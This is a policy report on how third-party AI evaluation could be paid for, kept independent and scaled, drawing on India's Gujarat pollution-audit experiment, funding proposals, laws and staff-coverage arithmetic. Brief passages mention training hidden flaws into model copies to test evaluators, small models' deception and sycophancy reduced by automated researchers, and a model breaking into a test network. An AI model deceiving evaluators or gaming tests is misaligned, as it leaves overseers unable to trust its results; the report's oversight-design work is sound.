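Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors since 1996. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution board. Plants chose and paid their own auditors. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so many auditors were probably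 not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly placed 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
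- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a full audit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

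To measure how honest auditors were under the old rules, the researchers also had the colleges check some of those plants without telling the auditors. Of the auditors' readings, 29% falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The gap was especially large for particulate matter (soot and dust). According to Duflo and colleagues' summary, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit when 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings.

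The new rules lowered the rate of false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, plants with more honest auditors also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This estimate is less secure than the one for honesty, because it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the most extreme readings, and the effect on air pollution alone was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The board rarely threatened to close plants slightly over the limit, but it often took severe action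 against those at more than ten times the limit.

The experiment tested all four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since an auditor nobody checks could simply keep the extra money. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

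J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that in 2015, after the experiment, Gujarat introduced statewide software that assigns auditors at random, and that plants now pay a fixed price. The state apparently saw no problem with polluters paying for audits as long as they could neither choose the auditor nor negotiate the fee, although the experiment did not test this version.

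### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment shows that certifying and rotating auditors may achieve little while the inspected company still chooses its auditor. This is relevant to AI because many proposals begin with licensing. Back-checks are harder to copy in AI. In Gujarat, the auditor and the checker measured the same pollutants at the same outlet with the same technology, but many AI tests have no agreed result, and organisations often report different scores for the same model even on the same benchmark.

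A bonus for matching the back-check could even penalize good work. If a hurried checker with poorer tools repeated the nonprofit's test of Calder 4, the model would probably score lower, and the nonprofit would lose its bonus because its own test was more thorough.

Back-checks could work for a fixed benchmark if the evaluator publishes the exact model version and settings. For an open-ended investigation, a second team could read a random sample of the logs and check whether they support the report. An AI regulator could also test evaluators against a known answer by having a hidden flaw trained into a copy of a model and counting how many evaluators find it. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by Rahman on contracts with a similar test, in which whoever commissions an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. Planted flaws might be easier to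 find than natural ones, but the test would at least expose evaluators who barely look.

Random assignment also needs enough qualified evaluators. The experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, but only a handful of organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in fields where auditors need time to learn, which would suit AI better than a new evaluator for every release.

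The largest difference between the Gujarat audits and AI evaluation is enforcement. A plant in Gujarat that refused an audit risked closure, and the dirtiest plants cleaned up when honest reports exposed them to penalties. AI developers can often refuse an evaluator, and bad results rarely lead to binding action. More honest evaluations would still inform customers, but they might change developers' behaviour much less than honest audits changed the plants'.

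### A simulated market

Experimenting on the whole market for AI evaluation would be difficult, so Dave and colleagues simulated it. The simulation has six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. They don't know exactly which abilities a benchmark rewards, but they learn from how their scores change. Language models make the organisations' decisions in some runs, and fixed rules make them in others.

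The main outcome is the gap between a developer's benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs best match that benchmark. Gaps can appear when benchmarks reward different abilities from the ones customers need and developers find that investing in scores pays off faster. The simulation also includes a simple kind of selective reporting:

published score = the higher of the last published score and the new score

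Each new score includes some random error, so a published score can rise even if the model hasn't improved. This resembles picking the best of many variants on Arena.

These results are hypotheses because the researchers chose many of the conditions that produce them. They set customers' needs by hand and gave reasoning and coding too much weight in the benchmarks, so some gap was likely from the start. They acknowledge that the gap is partly defined by the structure of the model. There is also no evidence that a language model playing a company's strategy team decides as a real team would. The simulation can suggest what to measure in a real market, such as whether customers become more satisfied with the top-ranked models after a benchmark hides its questions. It can't yet show much about who should pay, because it has only one evaluator and developers therefore can't choose a more lenient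 one.

### Ties of staff, family and money

METR says it takes no money from frontier companies, but its critics point to other ties. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety specialist who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Curi also reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models.

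The dates resolve the complaint about the investigation itself, but METR now also works inside OpenAI. The usual remedy is for people with a personal tie to stand aside, as AEF-1 provides, and disclose the tie to readers. Excluding everyone who has worked at a frontier company would remove many of the people who know how the models work.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds ties to developers that are easier to overlook. An evaluator who used to work at an AI company may still own shares in it that can't yet be sold. Another may hope for a job at the company under review, or work for an organisation that gets most of its contracts from one developer. A statement that an evaluator takes no developer money doesn't cover personal ties such as the shares or the hoped-for job.

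Money from donors can create a bias in the other direction. Leicht notes in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay from the time of OpenAI's o1 model, that the same donors fund evaluators and policy groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations. Opponents can therefore accuse the campaigners of seeking work for their partners. Leicht also argues that evaluators have an incentive to produce dramatic results, because frightening demonstrations attract attention and can help developers advertise their models' capabilities. METR's October judgement that the risk from Anthropic's models had been low doesn't fit this pattern, but one report can't settle the matter.

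Leicht would prefer commercial evaluators with no political mission, working for government institutes or civil society groups. This would separate the people who run the tests from those who campaign for them. But the evaluators would again be under pressure to please a client, though the client would no longer be the developer.

### Five ways to pay

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal intermediary between developers and auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled industry fund. Kalkar and colleagues propose a system of licensed independent verification organisations with compulsory fees. The table compares these proposals with current philanthropic and public funding.

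| Scheme | Who pays | Who assigns the evaluator | Who accredits | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, with government oversight | Not among the four main recommendations |
| Pooled industry fund | Frontier companies, perhaps with donors | The fund | The fund at first, accreditation bodies later | Left to future standards |
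| Licensed verification organisations | Companies, through compulsory fees | A separate fund administrator | A designation body | The fund reports combined findings, and full results go to the company and the designation body |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Nobody; evaluators choose their own work | Nobody | The evaluator, subject to the developer's terms before release |
| Public funding | Taxpayers | The government | The government | The government |

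The clearinghouse comes close to the Gujarat system because developers would pay without choosing their auditor. But its fee is optional, so a company that expects a bad report can stay out, and a member that dislikes its auditors can threaten to leave. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and therefore wants private auditors to do the work. But a federal clearinghouse that accredits and assigns those auditors could also come under political pressure.

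Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into the pooled fund. They estimated in 2025 that this would be about $10 million to $50 million for a top company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would rotate among companies after a set period. Evaluators would no longer depend on a single developer, but the industry could still stop contributing if their reports became too damaging. Kalkar and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to put the money in an irrevocable trust. Meta put $130 million into one to pay for six years of its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take that money back, but the board still relies on Meta for further funding.

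Kalkar and colleagues avoid this by making the fees compulsory, like those that drug companies pay towards the review of new medicines in the United States. Their fund administrator would screen evaluators for competence before comparing prices, and would pay them for following an agreed plan, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The designation body would recheck a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. Their scheme is the most complete of the five and the hardest to build, since most of its institutions and many of the test methods it needs don't exist yet.

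Lawmakers may also adopt the licence without the rest of the scheme. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state designate verification organisations but doesn't require any developer to use one. If developers go on choosing and paying their evaluators, a licence could give lenient ones the kind of official approval that the credit rating agencies had. Fathom, which promotes this model, argues in its *Congressional Briefing* that assurance providers would benefit from a marketplace that rewards rigour, but the old market in Gujarat rewarded low prices. Desai (2026), whose own firm sells accredited AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the AI auditors.

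Compulsory audits can also fail to achieve their purpose. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change what employers do.

Philanthropy lets an evaluator criticise a developer without losing its income, and it needs no new law. But the donors' interests determine which risks get attention, and evaluators may have to cut staff when those interests change. The danger of cuts is greater because a few funders support much of the work cited in frontier system cards. Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support a large system of evaluators.

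In theory, public funding suits a public good best because everyone who benefits from the results helps pay for them. It can take several forms. NIST, the US standards institute, has launched a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for tests on hidden data, beginning with three image-analysis tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre that could compete with industry for staff. NTIA, a US government agency, has supported giving researchers more computing power.

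But governments have interests of their own. They buy AI, want their countries' companies to succeed, and can keep embarrassing results secret. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports on a lawsuit that accuses US agencies of revealing too little about how they test frontier models. The group Protect Democracy has criticised the testing framework, and one allegation is that it could hide manipulation of AI systems. The allegations are unproven, but outsiders can't easily check them while the methods stay secret.

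Mixed funding could make an evaluator less dependent on any one payer. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, and committees independent of these sponsors evaluate its projects. An AI evaluator with similar funding would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, unless a law required access.

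## Staff, budgets and legal duties: can capacity grow as fast as releases?

Every scheme for paying evaluators relies on there being enough of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety testing of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes.

### Staff and money

The table combines that paper's estimates with government records, press reports and the organisations' own pages. A dash marks a figure missing from these sources.

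| Organisation | Staff | Yearly budget | Who pays | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million | Taxpayers | More than 30 |
| US CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | Less than a third of UK AISI's | $10 million, plus $5 million from a loan | Taxpayers | No total |
| EU AI Office | More than 125, not all technical | – | Taxpayers | – |
| METR | 21–50 | – | Mostly donors | 15 reports listed since 2023 |
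| Apollo Research | 15–20 | – | – | – |
| Singapore's institute | – | – | Taxpayers | Ran models in three joint tests |
| Kenya's institute | – | – | – | No record of running a model in those tests |

UK AISI is the best documented. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), gives the numbers of staff and models in its annual report. In October, HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million but didn't say over how many years (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The money would raise the yearly budget by 45% if spread over four years, or by 91% over two. Some of the budget pays for other people's research, through more than £15 million in grants.

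The US centre now calls itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds $5 million a year from a two-year, $10 million loan, and says the UK institute has almost six times the resulting $15 million. Both ratios imply a UK budget of between $80 million and $90 million. Congress assigned the US centre "up to" $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, so the allocation could be lower. The think tank IFP argues that even $15 million is too little for the centre's tasks. A bill in Congress would raise the budget to $20 million, and a draft of a larger bill would authorise $100 million.

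The centre has also struggled to keep its leaders. In April the White House removed a new director after four days, and the next one resigned within months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, a tenth of the centre's staff if it has about 30. ABC News reports that some critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money.

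In June the administration told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. US senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about the reports that month. The ban apparently doesn't cover Chinese models, because NIST lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June, and a later item on GLM-5.3. The government can still use unpublished tests of American models, but customers and researchers can't.

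The European Commission has said the AI Office has more than 125 staff, but that figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so not all the staff test models.

### Present and desired auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* compares outside testing in January 2026 with the system its writers want. Many of them work for organisations that would carry out the audits, such as AVERI, METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well and would also benefit from more of it.

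| | January 2026 | What the paper wants |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Mostly the same as the public's | Like that of trusted engineers inside the company |
| Effort | A fraction of what the best internal teams put in | At least as much as in other safety-critical industries |
| Timing | One-off tests whose results expire at an unknown date | Continuous monitoring, with findings downgraded as a system changes |
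| Scope | Mostly what the model can do | The whole company, including its security and governance |
| Participation | Voluntary, by a few developers | All frontier developers |

Nearly every change in the right-hand column adds work for each model, and the last one adds more models to evaluate. The paper defines four levels of assurance and describes the lowest as the most that current practice achieves. It recommends the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top two levels, which would have to rule out deception by the company, are not yet technically possible. According to the paper, evaluators could probably provide the lower levels widely, but they couldn't provide the highest to every frontier developer if all of them asked for it.

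Deeper evaluation work, such as embedding evaluators in a company, quickly uses up staff. METR's team of six at Anthropic equals 12% to 29% of METR's estimated staff in January. If five companies each took in three teams of that size, as the AI Evaluator Forum's call for several organisations per company might require, they would need 90 evaluators. That is 30% of the field if the field has 300 people.

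### What the law requires

A law can create demand for evaluators by requiring outside tests. Most current laws only require developers to disclose whether they had any.

| Law or policy | In effect | Does it require an outside evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | No, but the AI Office may carry one out |
| EU Code of Practice | Since August 2025, for developers that sign it | Yes, with exceptions |
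| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | No, only disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No, only disclosure |
| US Executive Order 14409 and the framework of August 2026 | Since June 2026 | No, government testing is voluntary |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (in practice, the most capable models) to evaluate them and to attack them as a malicious user might, but it lets developers do this testing themselves. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, which could create some demand for evaluators, but it doesn't require the Office to test anything.

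The Code of Practice goes further by committing developers that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test the model. In return, they get a recognised way of showing that they comply with the Act. They may skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the Code also covers monitoring after release, and that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it by January.

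The exception for failed searches is reasonable, because otherwise a shortage of evaluators could block a release. But it also weakens the duty most when evaluators are scarce. If nobody trained more of them, a developer could comply for years without an outside test. Publishing the failed searches would at least show funders which kinds of evaluator are missing.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state how far third-party evaluators were involved, but they can lawfully report no involvement. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's approach, doesn't require developers to hire an evaluator either. Disclosure may indirectly create some demand for evaluators, because a developer might not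 want to admit that nobody else tested its model.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up classified tests of models' hacking ability, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The order asks participating developers to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The framework that followed in August is also voluntary. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre is responsible for the unclassified tests, also under voluntary agreements.

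The order therefore creates work only for government testers. The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving some of that work to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's national security centre. These centres already employ technical staff, have secure buildings and don't depend on AI developers for money. Using them would add capacity faster than founding a new institute, although their staff presumably have other work.

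Unlike California's SB 813, the larger US bill that would authorise $100 million for the centre would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor. The companies wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations, according to Transformer. The bill's sponsors had not formally introduced it by the summer.

### Staff without control of the equipment

Headcounts overstate capacity when evaluators depend on others for computing and model access. In a November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing, data, money and model access that the test needs. They recorded who held each in twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025.

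Only two of the twelve projects gave African evaluators a high degree of independence: Sunbird AI, which tests speech recognition in Uganda, and SAfriSenti, run by two South African universities. Both controlled the design and the infrastructure. Where African researchers controlled the design but not the infrastructure, their independence was at most partial. This pattern partly reflects how Adan and colleagues define independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical conclusion.

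Computing power was not always the obstacle. Sunbird's main study used about 20 hours on a powerful graphics chip, or roughly $60 at an assumed $3 an hour. A Barcelona-led study of fetal ultrasound needed a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, but researchers elsewhere designed the test and analysed the results. According to Adan and colleagues, the African sites could not supply the necessary combination of expertise, institutional capacity and authority.

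Kenya's institute shows the same gap inside a government network. In the network's joint test of February 2025, the institute's staff labelled models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. By July they were also writing their own tasks. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the design of the July exercise without leading it, Kenya's was the only one with no record of running a model.

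This division of work mattered for the quality of the test because automated scoring in the July exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the people best able to spot mistakes in Kiswahili had little control over the scorer. The records don't show that the division caused the mistakes. They also don't suggest that roles simply followed national wealth, since Canada's role was similar to Kenya's.

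Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing. Providing that computing might add more capacity than hiring more people. All twelve African projects relied on grants, credits or other resources with an end date, which makes it hard to test a model again after an update.

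### Capacity against releases

A simple formula connects staff with releases:

coverage = capacity ÷ (models × work per model)

UK AISI has used roughly four staff-years for each model it tested, assuming it averaged 50 technical staff while growing to 100. The institute started in November 2023 and had tested just over 30 models by about March 2026, 2.4 years later (50 × 2.4 ÷ 30 = 4). The estimate includes research and building tests, so it is much higher than the time spent on each model. That work is still necessary, because an evaluator that stopped building new tests would soon have no useful ones to run.

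The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a light, automated test that takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and a report. Two people working on it for two weeks would use four person-weeks, or about 0.09 staff-years at 44 working weeks a year.

The next table assumes 300 evaluators worldwide. It uses the 74 releases on the curated list for 2024 as the yearly number of frontier releases, which is an overestimate because not all of them were at the frontier. The wider class adds 190 notable open-weight releases, for a total of 264, with no adjustment for any overlap.

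| Models to test each year | Staff-years needed | Coverage with 300 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 74 frontier releases, full test | 296 | 101% |
| 74 frontier releases, full test by two organisations | 592 | 51% |
| All 264 releases, full test | 1,056 | 28% |
| All 264 releases, light test, then a full test for one in five | 236 | 127% |
| The 44,000 repositories with most of the Hub's downloads, light test | 4,000 | 7.5% |

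On these assumptions, the world has just enough evaluators to test every frontier release once. Coverage falls to 68% if the field has 200 people instead of 300, or if a full test takes six staff-years. Evaluators also can't easily replace one another, because a specialist in viruses can't take over a hacking test. In practice, several organisations test the same OpenAI and Anthropic models, while *Frontier AI Auditing* reported no known third-party test of a Chinese model before its release.

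The cost can be estimated in the same way. UK AISI's budget comes to about £660,000 for each of its 100 technical staff. At that rate, a full test costs £2.6 million, and testing 74 releases would cost about £195 million a year. This estimate is probably too high, since the budget also covers grants and other research. Even £195 million is about three times the institute's budget, so a few countries could afford it together.

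These figures also assume that developers give evaluators enough access and time.

### What growth would take

Coverage stays the same only if capacity grows as fast as the number of models and the work per model combined:

required growth = (1 + growth in models) × (1 + growth in work per model) − 1

Nobody has measured how fast the work per model grows. If the number of models released and the work per model both rose by 25% a year, capacity would have to grow by 56% a year to keep pace, and 300 evaluators would have to become about 1,140 within three years. If the field grew by only 20% a year, coverage would fall from 100% to 45% in that time. The £120 million promised to UK AISI, spread over four years, would be a one-off budget increase of 45%, less than the 56% needed in a single year.

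The work per model could rise much faster than 25%. Models beat UK AISI's latest cyber range at the first attempt, so the next one will have to be harder. The reforms in *Frontier AI Auditing* would also add work, especially continuous monitoring, which would require evaluators to reassess a model after every important update.

The paper suggests training academic researchers, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and might welcome the income. It also suggests that large professional firms work with small specialist ones. It proposes accreditation with different levels, so that people without full credentials could do limited technical tasks while they learn. Legal risk may slow recruitment, because a small firm could earn a modest fee for an audit and then face a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell. The paper also recommends a carefully limited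 safe harbour for auditors.

These measures could fairly soon increase the number of people who can run standard tests, but training someone to lead an investigation of a frontier company probably takes years.

### Choosing which models to test

Evaluators already choose which models to test. UK AISI has said that in its early work it concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It also suggested retesting a model when something changes the risk, for example if the developer adds web search or lets customers train the model further, or if outside researchers find a better way to draw out its abilities.

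The institute's early scheme had three tiers, starting with a light test. If that gave worrying or surprising results, staff would spend one to two weeks on a standard test with some manual work. A large jump in ability would lead to several weeks of intensive expert testing, perhaps including a study of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task.

Choosing which models to test fully according to risk would greatly reduce the staff needed. Full tests for all 264 releases would take 1,056 staff-years. A light test for each, followed by a full test for the most worrying fifth, would take 236. The same 300 people could then cover all the releases instead of only 28%, with 64 people free for other work.

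Much depends on whether the light test picks the right fifth. If 53 of the 264 models need a full test and the light test finds 80% of them, about 11 risky models a year would pass with only a quick check. UK AISI describes light tests as low in accuracy and says it is an open question how often they would miss something a deeper test would find. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a later warning from the institute that lower-budget tests can underestimate a model's hacking ability. An evaluator could check for missed risks by giving full tests to a few randomly chosen models that passed the light one. Ten such checks a year would take 40 staff-years, which still fits within the 300.

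Choosing models by use gives a different list. Light tests of the 1,000 most downloaded open-weight models would take about 91 staff-years in the first year. Later years would need less staff time, because many of the most popular models are old and rarely change. These tests would help hospitals and businesses that run such models, but would miss a dangerous new model until many people had downloaded it. They would also leave out closed models, whose usage figures would have to come from their developers.

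A national institute concerned about weapons should therefore choose what to evaluate by risk, and a consumer body should choose by use. The danger is that everyone chooses by risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds that evaluators with privileged access concentrate on biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear and deception risks, and give far less attention to companies' internal practices.

### Automation in place of staff

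If AI can do some of the evaluators' work, the field needs fewer people. With demand growing by 56% a year, automation would have to remove 36% of the remaining human work on each model every year to maintain coverage without hiring anyone. That could be possible for a while, since software already runs most benchmarks and models do much of the grading.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is evidence that AI can do safety research when it has a score to measure its progress.

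The hardest parts of an evaluator's work often have no such score. They include deciding which danger to look for, whether a test measures it, and whether a surprising result is real or comes from a fault in the set-up. The agents also repaired known failures in small models, which is a different job from finding unknown ones in a frontier model.

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgement more directly by asking models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of safety research ideas. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The human figure suggests that experts often disagree about such proposals.

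Newer models did no better in Sarah Wang's November rerun. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* found that recent models scored near chance and OpenAI's strongest public model scored below it. That model had just broken into UK AISI's hardest test network in all twelve attempts. Choosing between research proposals isn't the same as judging an evaluation, but the contrast suggests that this kind of judgement doesn't automatically improve with technical skill.

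Evaluators can therefore use AI most safely for work that a person can check, such as running tasks, searching logs and repeating an old test on an updated model. Checking still takes time, as the Hugging Face investigators found with GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis. Evaluators also become less independent if they rely on a developer's model to judge that developer's systems, though using another company's model would reduce this problem.

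The work that needs human judgement limits how much automation can save. If AI took over half of the work on each model at no cost, the same staff could test twice as many models. Demand growing by 56% a year would use up that gain in about a year and a half. After that, the field would again need more people, or models with much better judgement.
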